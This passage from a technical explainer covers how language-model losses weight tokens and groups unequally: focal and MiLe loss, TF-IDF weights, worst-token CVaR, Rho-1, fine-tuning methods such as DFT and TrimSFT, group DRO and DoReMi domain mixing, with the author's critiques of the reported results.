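| Margin 1 | 9.33 | 53.0% | 17.30 | 37.1% |
| Margin 1, separated embeddings | 9.18 | 52.7% | 13.91 | 45.4% |
| Margin 0.6, separated embeddings | 14.94 | 52.7% | 19.94 | 48.7% |
| Margin 1, rescaled logits in training | 5.24 | 52.4% | 10.46 | 34.6% |

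Accuracy on the rare language rose from 31.5 to 48.7 per cent without falling on the common one, but perplexity became much worse on both. The downward pushes help keep a symbol's probability in line with its frequency, as the cancellation under gradient descent shows. With a margin of 0.6, training stops pushing down any symbol less than 55 per cent as probable as the correct one. As a result, many wrong symbols together keep too much probability.

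Dividing the logits by a constant after training fixes most of this. With the best constant for each language, the margin of 0.6 gave perplexities of 5.15 on the common language and 6.17 on the rare one, compared with 5.01 and 10.63 for ordinary training. Turumtaev chose the constants on the same validation text used to report the results, which makes them look slightly better than they should. When the rescaling was part of training, perplexity stayed close to its original level in both languages, but accuracy on the rare one rose by only 3 points.

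The artificial language also makes the task unusually easy, since every rare symbol has a common counterpart with exactly the same use. The modified model could match these pairs and apply what it had learned from the other 98 per cent of the text. In a check of four symbols for the letter A, counterparts in the other language and letter case were among the three nearest vectors in 10 of 12 comparisons, compared with none for the ordinary model. Words in real languages rarely correspond so exactly, and results from an 800,000-parameter model don't establish how much of the gain would remain in a large one.

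## Losses that give tokens unequal weight

The experiments in the last section mostly left the loss alone and changed other parts of training. Developers can also change the loss itself, by multiplying each token's loss by a weight $w_t$:

$$L_w = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \ln P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Ordinary cross-entropy gives every token a weight of one. Repeating selected documents is a cruder way to shift emphasis than weighting individual tokens because, as Su and colleagues point out, it repeats a document's common tokens along with its rare ones.

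### What a weight does to the best prediction

Some weights depend only on the context, such as a double weight on every token in legal documents. Such a weight multiplies the expected loss at a position by a constant, so the best prediction there is still the true distribution. The weight matters because a real model has limited capacity and training time, and will fit the heavily weighted contexts better at the expense of others.

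Even a large weight guarantees little for very rare groups. If a group makes up a millionth of the corpus and gets a weight of 1,000, a weighted mean excess of 0.05 nats limits the group's own mean excess to about 50 nats, down from the earlier limit of 50,000. A model that guesses uniformly on that group would still be within the limit.

Other weights depend on the token that came next, and these change the best prediction. If token $v$ has true probability $p(v)$ and weight $w(v)$, the weighted loss is lowest at

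$$q(v) = \frac{w(v)\,p(v)}{\sum_u w(u)\,p(u)}$$

Suppose two tokens can follow a context, with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the loss gives them weights of 1 and 5. A model that minimizes this weighted loss predicts 0.64 and 0.36, which gives the rare token more than three times its true probability. Anyone who knows the weights can correct this by dividing each predicted probability by its token's weight and rescaling the results to sum to 1, but the correction is only accurate to the extent that the model has reached the optimum.

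Many methods compute the weight from the model's predictions. They usually treat this weight as a constant when calculating the gradient, and training then settles where the formula above holds for the token weights at that point.

### How strongly each loss corrects a neglected token

Cross-entropy already gives hard tokens large gradients, as shown earlier. When the correct token has a probability of 0.01, the gradient is a hundred times as large as it would be if the loss were minus the probability. Weighting hard tokens even more heavily is therefore a less obvious remedy for rare failures than it may seem.

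The table compares five losses at a position where two tokens are possible. The middle columns show the size of the gradient on the correct token's logit, and the last column shows the best predictions when the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

| Loss when the correct token has probability $q$ | Gradient at $q = 0.01$ | Gradient at $q = 0.99$ | Best predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, $-\ln q$ | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 and 0.10 |
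| Focal loss, $-(1-q)\ln q$ | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.90 and 0.10 |
| $2(1-\sqrt{q})$ | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.99 and 0.01 |
| $1-q$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 and 0 |

Focal loss, treated here as a log loss whose weight $1-q$ is held constant when taking the gradient, shifts the emphasis to difficult tokens by greatly reducing the gradient on easy ones. Its gradient on difficult tokens is no larger than that of the log loss. The last two losses, $2(1-\sqrt{q})$ and $1-q$, can't exceed 2 and 1 respectively. They belong to a family, $(1-q^\alpha)/\alpha$, that approaches the log loss as $\alpha$ goes to zero. Both lead the model to give the likelier token too much probability, and both have very small gradients when the model gives the correct token a very low probability. A new model would therefore learn very little from them, because at the start of pretraining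 it gives every token a probability of about 1 in 50,000.

The Brier score is the squared-error rule mentioned earlier, $\sum_v (q(v) - y(v))^2$, where $y(v)$ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for the rest. It is strictly proper but bounded, and its expected excess is $\sum_v (p(v)-q(v))^2$. A model that gives zero probability to a token with a true probability of 0.001 raises its Brier score by at most about two millionths, while its expected log loss becomes infinite. A proper loss has the right optimum but may penalize errors on rare outcomes very little. None of the training experiments below compares the Brier score with cross-entropy.

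### Focal loss and MiLe loss

Focal loss comes from object detection, where background regions of an image far outnumber the objects. It is $-(1-q)^\gamma \ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and a higher $\gamma$ further reduces the weight of easy cases. Su and colleagues tried it in language-model pretraining, but objected that it treats a token as difficult whenever several continuations are reasonable.

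Their alternative, MiLe loss, takes its weight from the entropy $H(q)$ of the model's whole prediction:

$$-\bigl(1 + H(q)\bigr)^\gamma \ln q(x_t)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the weight is 1 when the model is certain and at most 11.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The weight depends only on the context, so the true distribution remains the best prediction if the gradient treats the weight as a constant. If the gradient also flows through the weight, the model can lower its loss by becoming more confident. In the example, the best prediction for the more likely token then rises from 0.90 to about 0.94.

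Su and colleagues trained models with each loss on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, using $\gamma = 1$. The table gives accuracy in per cent with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Model and test | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | MiLe loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 468M parameters, mean of eight reasoning tests | 47.7 | 48.5 | 48.9 |
| 1.2B parameters, same tests | 51.8 | 52.8 | 52.7 |
| 6.7B parameters, same tests | 58.7 | 58.5 | 59.7 |
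| 6.7B parameters, TriviaQA | 26.3 | 27.3 | 28.8 |

Focal loss no longer had an advantage on the reasoning tests at 6.7 billion parameters. MiLe loss still led by about one point, and by 1.3 points when training continued to 200 billion tokens. TriviaQA tests recall of facts, many of them uncommon, but Su and colleagues don't separate its questions by how often the facts occur in the corpus. The tables also don't show how much results vary between training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of a one-point difference is due to chance.

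Unlike most work on token weights, this study measured performance on rare tokens. With $\gamma = 1$, perplexity on the validation text rose from 5.473 to 5.492, an increase of 0.003 nats in mean cross-entropy. Perplexity fell noticeably on medium-frequency and rare tokens and rose slightly on common ones. Someone who judged MiLe loss by mean cross-entropy would have rejected it, although it improved predictions of the rarest fifth of the text. A model can look better on rare tokens merely by giving them too much probability, but the formula for MiLe loss doesn't favour rare outcomes within a given context, so the gain may well be real. It could come from better predictions in the uncertain contexts where rare tokens tend to appear.

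Larger values of $\gamma$ raised perplexity more. At $\gamma = 5$, it reached 6.317, an increase of 0.14 nats in cross-entropy. Su and colleagues also warn that noisy text tends to produce uncertain predictions, so the loss would give it a high weight.

### Weights from word counts

Search engines have long ranked words by TF-IDF, which multiplies a word's count within a document by a measure of how few documents contain it. Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, use this product as a token's weight. They count documents over the last 16 batches, and the weight before rescaling is

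$$w = \mathrm{tf} \times \left(\ln\frac{1+N}{1+\mathrm{df}} + 1\right)$$

Here tf is the number of times the token occurs in its sequence, $N$ is the number of recent sequences, and df is the number of those that contain the token. The weights are then rescaled to average one.

With batches of eight, $N$ is 128. The second factor is 1 for a token found in every sequence and 5.2 for a token found in only one. If tokens occur equally often within their sequence, their relative weights are close to the 1 and 5 in the earlier example, so the model would learn to overestimate rare words. But the first factor lowers the relative weight of rare words. If "the" occurs ten times in a sequence, its weight is 10, almost twice that of a rare word that occurs once. Li and colleagues describe the method as reducing the weight of words like "the", but their formula does this only when such words don't repeat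 much.

They continued training five existing models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary sequences, plus 100 special sequences repeated ten times each. Then they gave the models the start of each special sequence and measured the longest string that the output shared with the original continuation. In runs that trained only a small set of added parameters, the new loss shortened this string by 14 per cent on average. In one run that updated all the parameters of a 1.1-billion-parameter model, its average length fell from 8.3 to 3.5 tokens.

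Li and colleagues also tested perplexity, summarisation and question answering about a given passage, and report that the new loss preserved performance. None of these tests measures predictions of rare tokens or recall of rare facts. Less memorisation could be harmful for arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

### Training on the worst tokens in each batch

Another approach is to skip the easiest tokens. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *ESLM*, rank the tokens in each batch by their loss $\ell$, drop the lowest share $\alpha$ and average over the rest. The result is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction of cases:

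$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\, \ell - \eta)\bigr]\right\}$$

The value of $\eta$ that achieves the minimum is the cut-off between dropped and kept tokens.

Whether a position counts toward the loss depends on which token came next, so the optimum changes. Suppose the cut-off is $t$ nats. Once the most likely token at a position has a probability above $e^{-t}$, the method drops it whenever it occurs, while the other possible tokens stay in the loss and push its probability down. Training therefore does not push any probability above $e^{-t}$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, the cut-off would be the median loss. The median was 0.61 nats for the children's story model used as the teacher in the distillation experiment described earlier, which would cap every probability at about 54 per cent.

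Bal and colleagues found that values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.2 worked best, and they used 0.1 in most experiments. At these values, the dropped tokens have losses so close to zero that they would have contributed almost nothing, so the method stays close to ordinary cross-entropy. In the thirteen-token García Márquez phrase, it would drop about one token, probably the "í", whose loss was below 0.01 nats.

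A second version of the method ranks tokens by the entropy of the model's prediction. Entropy depends only on the context, so this version doesn't cap confidence in the same way. However, unlike the version based on loss, it drops positions where the model is confident and wrong, which are the mistakes that most need correcting.

Bal and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 to 774 million parameters from scratch. The new method needed an estimated 5.85 per cent fewer arithmetic operations on average than ordinary training to reach the same validation loss. The saving in time may be smaller, because later tokens still use a dropped token as context, and Helm and colleagues note that giving tokens a weight of zero does not speed up the backward pass (the calculation of the gradients) in an ordinary transformer.

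The 124-million-parameter model averaged 39.1 per cent over nine benchmarks, compared with 38.4 per cent for ordinary training with equal computation. The paper calls this a significant improvement, but the errors reported in its table imply an uncertainty of about 0.6 points in each average. Half the gain comes from COPA, a set of 100 questions on which the new model answered three more correctly. The scores are also the best each model reached at any time during training, which tends to favour the model whose scores fluctuate more.

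Bal and colleagues' only evidence on rare tokens consists of examples in which the method selects rare or ambiguous words. They don't measure whether the model predicts such words better afterwards. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, was 16.0 per cent, compared with 17.0 per cent for ordinary training. The difference is small enough to be chance.

### Separating noise from what a model can learn

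All methods that favour difficult tokens have trouble with text that nobody could predict. If a web page contains a random serial number, the loss on each digit stays at 2.30 nats however long training continues, and MiLe loss with $\gamma = 1$ would give each digit 3.3 times the weight of a token the model is sure of. Misspellings and names like "Biscuit" cause the same problem. The extra weight wastes training time and model capacity on these tokens, and if it depends on which token came next rather than only on the context, the model also learns the wrong probabilities.

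*Rho-1* (2024) proposed using a second model to recognise such tokens. The idea came from tracking the loss on individual tokens while an already trained model was trained further. As *ssToken* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarises it, the tokens worth training on are those whose loss starts high and then falls. Tokens whose loss is low throughout offer little to learn, and those whose loss stays high or rises are likely to be noise.

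The method first trains a reference model on text of high quality. Each token's score is the current model's loss minus the reference model's loss:

$$s(x_t) = \ln \frac{q_{\text{ref}}(x_t)}{q(x_t)}$$

Training then uses only the tokens with the highest scores. The reference model's loss serves as an estimate of how predictable a token is. If the reference were a perfect predictor, the average score over all tokens would be exactly the model's excess loss. Four invented cases show how the selection works:

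| Token | Current model's loss | Reference model's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog's name at first mention | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0 |
| A minus sign that follows from the previous line | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| "is" in a stock phrase | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| LaTeX code of a kind missing from the reference's data | 5.0 | 12.9 | −7.9 |

The method correctly selects the minus sign and skips the dog's name, even though the name's loss is three times as high. But it also skips the LaTeX code, which the current model could have learned. In the Paloma measurements, the model trained on filtered web pages had a loss of 12.9 nats on arXiv papers. The method cannot distinguish a small domain that the reference model has never seen from noise. It therefore handles rare cases only as well as the reference model's data covers them, and data chosen for quality may leave out unusual text.

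*Rho-1* reports that the method works for both mathematical and general text, and Qin and colleagues describe its gains over training on all tokens as substantial. Those gains came from continuing to train existing models. When Bal and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch, Rho-1 averaged 38.5 per cent on the nine benchmarks, against 38.4 per cent for ordinary training. This suggests that the benefit depends on having a good starting model and a reference suited to the task. It doesn't refute the original result, because the setting was different and the models were very small.

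Helm and colleagues adapted the idea to tokens that depend on distant text. They gave more weight to tokens whose loss differed between a long and a short context, whether the longer context raised or lowered it. They used this weighting to extend the context window of Llama-3 8B from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

| Token weights | LongBench | RULER | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 44.4 | 89.9 | 63.4 |
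| Selected tokens only, scored against a frozen copy of the original model | 45.1 | 90.4 | 63.7 |
| Selected tokens only, scored against the same model with its context cut short | 46.5 | 90.4 | 60.2 |

These gains are modest, and the version with the largest gain on LongBench lost three points on MMLU. Still, Helm and colleagues chose their hard cases in advance and then tested the ability those cases require, which few other studies of token weights do. They observe that uniform weights would be better with unlimited data, because the true distribution would then be the optimum. They argue that unequal weights are worth trying because real corpora contain too few long-range dependencies.

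### Why fine-tuning methods often do the reverse

In fine-tuning, several recent methods reduce the weight of hard tokens. The simplest, DFT, from *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), multiplies each token's loss by $q$, the probability the model gave that token. The gradient of $-\ln q$ is the gradient of $-q$ divided by $q$, so the weight cancels the division, and training in effect minimises the bounded loss $1-q$. Tokens with very low probability then have little effect on training. In the paper's comparison on mathematical problems, DFT raised average accuracy from the base model's 15.9 per cent to 31.6 per cent.

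Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, tested weights in both directions. They fine-tuned six base models on 20,000 maths problems with written solutions and scored eight attempts at each problem in five test sets. Their method, TrimSFT, favours tokens of medium difficulty. It measures how far the correct token's logit is above that of the most likely alternative and gives the greatest weight to a gap of 1.5, where the correct token is about 4.5 times as likely as the alternative. The weight falls to 17 per cent when the two are equally likely and to almost nothing when the alternative is 4.5 times as likely. Tokens the model already predicts with near certainty also get almost no weight.

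| Base model | Before fine-tuning | Equal weights | Focal loss | DFT | TrimSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.9% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.2% | 8.8% | 2.7% | 15.7% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 14.6% | 15.5% | 3.3% | 29.3% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 20.4% | 21.0% | 6.0% | 35.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 17.1% | 19.3% | 4.3% | 28.4% | 29.0% |

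Focal loss was far worse than equal weights for every model, and it left the three Qwen models much worse than before fine-tuning. This could be partly because predicting the true probabilities does not minimise focal loss. With $\gamma = 1$ and two possible tokens, the best prediction for a token with a true probability of 99 per cent is 91 per cent. If a solution has 20 points where a wrong token ruins the answer, the chance of sampling the right token at all of them falls from 82 to 15 per cent. The more likely token still ranks first, so a multiple-choice test that compares fixed answers would show less damage. This may be why focal loss looked harmless in the pretraining experiments of Su and colleagues.

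Jia and colleagues argue that many hard tokens in the solutions are noisy or beyond the model's current ability, and that their large gradients outweigh those from more useful tokens. Fine-tuning also starts from a capable model, which would often phrase a step differently from the written solution. Training it to copy that phrasing can disrupt problem-solving methods that already work. Pretraining starts without such abilities, and nearly every token is hard at first, so the success of these losses in fine-tuning doesn't show that pretraining should give hard tokens less weight.

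Results on AIME 2024, the hardest test set, are more mixed. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math 7B with equal weights reduced its accuracy from 11.7 to 1.7 per cent. Accuracy stayed at 11.7 per cent with DFT and fell to 8.8 per cent with TrimSFT, so these methods prevented most or all of the drop but did not improve on the original model. In a separate comparison on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Jia and colleagues reduced the weight of hard tokens but kept easy ones at full weight. This did about as well as the two-sided method on easier tests but worse on AIME at all three settings, scoring 7.5 per cent against 12.1 at one of them. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so that difference is little more than one problem.

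Ignoring hard tokens can also do harm that appears only after further training. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on logic puzzles with a wide range of losses, including the bounded family above, and then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-1.7B, a loss that skipped every token below a certain probability gave the best accuracy after fine-tuning but the worst after reinforcement learning, below that of equal weights. This fits the idea that a model needs to keep some probability on unusual answers so that later training can find them. But the success rate over many samples did not always predict the final ranking either, so it is a less reliable guide than Malladi and colleagues' experiments suggested.

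Zhang and colleagues propose weighting a token by what follows it. Their method compares how likely the rest of the solution is under the model being trained and under the model that wrote the solution. A surprising token keeps its weight if the model being trained could plausibly continue the same way, and loses weight if it would almost never do so. On the logic puzzles, this raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy, measured after reinforcement learning, from 13.1 to 38.3 per cent. The method requires the probability that the original writer gave each token, or a substitute. These probabilities are not available for ordinary web text.

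Unequal weights may also cause a model to lose other knowledge. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) added DFT's weights to a method for teaching models facts about housing. The score on the training material rose from 0.772 to 0.790, though it fell in one of the three runs. The score on held-out material fell from 0.604 to 0.542, and it fell in every run. Three runs are too few for either result to be conclusive, but the evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit.

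Researchers disagree on whether to favour tokens that a model is already learning. Qin and colleagues replace Rho-1's reference model with an earlier version of the model itself and keep the tokens whose loss has fallen most since that version, along with those that attend most to the prompt. With models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, this improved on ordinary fine-tuning by up to 4.3 per cent. The TailSFT method of Malladi and colleagues, described earlier, does the opposite and skips the responses whose loss has fallen most. Qin and colleagues wanted better scores on standard benchmarks, while Malladi and colleagues wanted the model to still be able to produce rare correct answers when sampled repeatedly. Tokens that a model has not begun to learn would rank low in Qin and colleagues' selection.

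### Predicting further ahead and rewarding correct guesses

Multi-token prediction gives tokens unequal influence without explicit weights. At each position, the model predicts several of the following tokens, and each prediction has its own cross-entropy. Suppose a solution can continue with either of two methods, and the choice of method determines the next four tokens. Just before the choice, a model that can't tell which method is coming has a loss of 0.69 nats on the next token. If it must predict all four tokens from that point, its loss is 0.69 nats on each, or 2.77 in total. Learning to foresee the choice would therefore reduce the loss by four times as much. This gives decisive tokens more influence on training, but they aren't necessarily rare, and the calculation doesn't show that a trained model would handle them better.

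In reinforcement pre-training, the model may reason before it guesses the next token, and it earns a reward if the guess is right. Without the reasoning, the expected reward would be $q$, the probability of the correct token. Maximising it would be the same as minimising the bounded loss $1-q$, which responds weakly to neglected tokens. Any benefit for hard cases therefore has to come from the reasoning or from a different reward.

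Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report results by difficulty in *LoopRPT*. They used Ouro, a family of models that can pass their internal state through the same layers up to four times before predicting a token. They concentrated training on tokens about which a slowly updated copy of the model was uncertain. The reward was the increase in the correct token's log probability relative to that copy, with a penalty for extra passes. Using log probability avoids the weakness of a right-or-wrong reward.

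The table shows how often the top prediction was correct on held-out maths text when the models used all four passes. Difficulty here means the entropy of the original model's prediction.

| Model | Tokens | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | Easy | 74.6% | 75.4% |
| Ouro 1.4B | Medium | 57.3% | 58.3% |
| Ouro 1.4B | Hard | 33.8% | 34.7% |
| Ouro 2.6B | Easy | 74.3% | 76.9% |
| Ouro 2.6B | Medium | 57.2% | 61.2% |
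| Ouro 2.6B | Hard | 34.5% | 38.1% |

Accuracy rose at every level of difficulty, and in both models the largest gain was on tokens of medium difficulty. Despite the name, this was further training of finished models on about 4,200 competition problems. The table compares each model with its own earlier state, so some of the gain may come from the extra training on maths text. Tokens were counted as hard if the original model was uncertain about them, which includes places where several continuations were equally good. Hard tokens are therefore not necessarily rare, and a rare case that the original model got confidently wrong would be counted as easy.

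## Training for the worst group instead of the average

A high loss on one token could mean that a model predicts a whole kind of text poorly, or only that the token belongs to a name no model could predict. The mean loss over a group of documents, such as legal texts or web pages in Welsh, is more informative because chance variation partly averages out. A developer can therefore choose the groups that matter and train the model to minimize the mean loss on whichever group has the highest.

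### The worst-group objective

This approach is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the mean loss on group $g$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_{\lambda} \sum_g \lambda_g L_g(\theta)$$

where the weights $\lambda_g$ are at least zero and add up to one. The two forms are equal because a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. Ordinary training instead fixes each weight at the group's share of the corpus.

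The second form leads to a practical algorithm, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, describe roughly as follows:

1. Estimate a group's loss on a small sample, multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale all the weights to add up to one.
2. Take a gradient step on the model's parameters, with each group's loss multiplied by its weight.

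While the weights are fixed, the objective is an average again, so small batches give a usable gradient.

Raw loss is a poor way to choose the worst group. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.10 nats per token on code and 3.55 on poetry, of which 1.00 and 3.50 are irreducible. Group DRO treats poetry as the worst group, although the loss on code can fall twice as far. With equal starting weights and a step size of 1, poetry has 92 per cent of the weight after one update and over 99 per cent after two. Since the loss on poetry cannot fall below 3.50, code regains weight only if its own loss rises above that of poetry. If the loss on poetry is 3.50, the objective has the same value whether the loss on code is 1.00 or 3.49.

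Subtracting the irreducible parts leaves 0.10 for code and 0.05 for poetry, which puts code first. Since nobody knows the irreducible parts, researchers subtract the loss of a reference model instead. The reference can be a weak model if its loss is above the irreducible loss by the same amount on every group. If that amount is 0.30 nats, the differences are −0.20 for code and −0.25 for poetry, and code still comes first. But if the reference is 0.08 nats above on code and 0.01 on poetry, the differences are 0.02 and 0.04, and the method picks poetry again. As with Rho-1, a group that the reference model has learned badly looks like one that no model could learn.

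### Reviews among the news

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, tried a worst-group objective on small transformers. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When they kept all the reviews but added nine news sentences to the training set for every review sentence, perplexity on reviews rose to 43.

Oren and colleagues first considered the average loss over the worst fifth of sentences, a sentence-level version of the CVaR objective from the last section. This raised perplexity above 80, because the hardest sentences can be garbled. They then sorted sentences automatically into ten topics and applied CVaR to the topics. A topic's weight can be at most five times its share of the training data. If three topics have shares of 10, 20 and 70 per cent, and excess loss is highest for the smallest topic and lowest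 for the largest, their weights become 50, 50 and 0 per cent. In practice, they never let a topic fall below a tenth of its normal weight. They estimated how hard each topic is from the loss of a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it.

On the mixture with 10 per cent reviews, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training, which undid about half the damage. The reduction was 4 points on hotel reviews from another website, which were not in the training data. Without the correction for topic difficulty, training concentrated almost entirely on news, which has the higher entropy, like poetry in the example above, and the model did worse on reviews.

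The gain of 5.5 points is about 0.14 nats per token, and much of it may come from giving reviews a higher probability, not from predicting their text better. At the start of an isolated sentence, a perfect model of the mixture can't predict for certain whether a review or a news story will follow. If reviews make up 10 per cent of the mixture, this uncertainty adds $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats to the total loss on a review sentence. If training raises the weight of reviews to 50 per cent, it adds 0.69 nats. The difference of 1.61 nats, spread over a sentence of 12 tokens, is 0.13 nats per token. In a document of 1,000 tokens it would be only 0.0016 nats per token, so the benefit could be much smaller in ordinary pretraining, where documents are longer.

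### When a model can fit every training example

Low training loss on the worst group doesn't guarantee good results on new examples from that group. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on three classification tasks. In Waterbirds, a network classifies photographs as waterbirds or landbirds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, it predicts the hair colour of celebrities, few of whom are blond men. In MultiNLI, it predicts whether one sentence follows from another, and "not" or "never" usually signals a contradiction. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the worst group.

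| Task and setting | Ordinary training: training data | Ordinary training: test data | Group DRO: training data | Group DRO: test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong weight penalty | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| CelebA, standard | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong weight penalty | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
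| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

In the standard setting, the networks fitted nearly every training example, so the loss was close to zero in every group and there was almost nothing left for group DRO to improve. On CelebA and MultiNLI, group DRO made little or no difference to the test results.

Sagawa and colleagues then prevented a perfect fit by stopping early or by penalising large weights a thousand to ten thousand times more strongly than usual. Under the strong penalty, ordinary training no longer fit the rare group well, much as strong weight decay raised the loss on rare tokens in Pinto and colleagues' experiment. Group DRO kept training accuracy on that group high, and most of that accuracy carried over to new examples. The strong penalty did not help on MultiNLI, where early stopping worked better.

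The same reasoning explains why fixed weights on examples can lose their effect. If a network can bring the loss on every example close to zero, it nearly minimises the weighted loss for any choice of positive weights. A weight of 100 then multiplies a gradient that is close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues cite experiments by Byrd and Lipton (2019) in which example weights had little effect on neural networks trained without regularisation, which covers measures, such as penalties on large parameters, that limit how closely a model fits its training data.

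Even with regularisation, the usual weighting, which gives every group equal weight, may not protect the worst group. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled every group equally often, worst-group accuracy came close to that of group DRO on two tasks, but on MultiNLI it was only 64.8 per cent, compared with 66.4 for ordinary training and 77.7 for group DRO. They also construct an example in which no fixed weights lead to the group DRO solution, because the loss is not convex.

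This result probably doesn't apply to most pretraining. Text has irreducible loss, so a model that sees each document once can't bring its loss to zero, and the gradients don't vanish. A model with limited capacity also has to trade lower loss on some domains for higher loss on others, and the weights influence that tradeoff. With unlimited capacity and data, a weight that depends only on the context would have no effect either, because the best prediction for each context would stay the same.

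A small domain that developers repeat many times is an exception, because the model may memorise it and have a low training loss there even if it predicts new text from that domain poorly. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that when the model sees each document only once, the loss on each domain is so noisy that domain weights learned from it can swing widely during training.

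### DoReMi

The best-known use of group DRO in pretraining is a method for choosing how much of each domain to include. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, proceed in three stages:

1. They train a reference model with 280 million parameters on the default mixture.
2. They train a second model of the same size with group DRO, using its loss relative to the reference, and record the average weight of each domain over the whole run.
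3. They discard the second model and train one with 8 billion parameters on data sampled according to those weights.

The final model uses ordinary cross-entropy. Group DRO only determines which average it minimises.

On the Pile, which has 22 domains, the new mixture raised average accuracy on five tests by 6.5 points. The model matched the final accuracy of the default mixture after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8 per cent as much computation as training the large one. These are some of the changes in the mixture:

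| Domain | Default share | DoReMi share |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages (Pile-CC) | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Philosophy papers | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| GitHub | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| arXiv papers | 10.5% | 0.4% |

A method designed to help the worst domain gave most of the weight to general web pages and cut the share of arXiv papers by a factor of 29, yet perplexity fell in all 22 domains. Xie and colleagues suggest that domains with very low or very high entropy need few examples, and that learning from the other domains carries over to them. Even at its reduced share, arXiv supplied about 380 million tokens over the training run.

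An approximation in the method may also have affected the weights. The algorithm needs losses of at least zero, so Xie and colleagues count the difference in loss as zero on any token where the model does better than the reference. If a model is 0.5 nats worse than the reference on half the tokens and 0.5 nats better on the rest, the true average difference is zero, but the method computes 0.25. Domains where the two models' losses differ a lot on individual tokens can therefore gain weight even if neither model is better on average.

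The weights depend partly on the size of the model used in the second stage. With a model of one billion parameters, a different collection of web pages gained the most weight. The makers of the Pile chose its default shares only roughly, so those shares are an easy baseline to beat. On another corpus, which has eight domains, the first round of DoReMi did about as well as equal shares. After a second round, the mixture matched one that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

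A later comparison was less favourable. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) reports the loss on five tests for several mixtures. The table shows the results for the largest computing budget. The two DoReMi versions appear to differ in the mixture they start from.

| Mixture | ARC (science questions) | MMLU (exam questions) | MATH | MBPP (programming) | Flores (translation) |
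|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi, proportional | 1.48 | 1.51 | 1.47 | 1.20 | 2.54 |
| DoReMi, uniform | 1.96 | 1.77 | 2.42 | 3.74 | 6.02 |
| Shares from OLMo, an open model | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.18 | 1.02 | 2.55 |

The OLMo mixture had a lower loss than DoReMi on four tests and nearly the same loss on the fifth. DoReMi did better only on translation with less computation, where its loss at the smallest budget was 4.16, compared with 4.78 for OLMo. The poor results of the uniform version suggest that the method depends heavily on its starting mixture.

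### Domain mixing after DoReMi

Most recent methods for choosing a mixture have gone back to optimising an average. *CausalMix* (2026) describes one of them, RegMix, which trains many small models on different mixtures, fits a regression that predicts performance from the mixture, and uses the mixture with the best prediction. In *Olmix*, Mayee Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) developed a similar method for the open model Olmo 3 and used it to minimise the average loss on correct answers across 52 tasks.

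For a one-billion-parameter model and 64 domains, the best mixture improved average performance across tasks by 12 per cent compared with sampling domains in proportion to their size. It also matched the performance of proportional sampling in a third of the training steps. These gains are larger and better documented than those shown for group DRO, but an average over tasks can hide a failure on one task, just as an average over tokens can hide a failure on rare cases.

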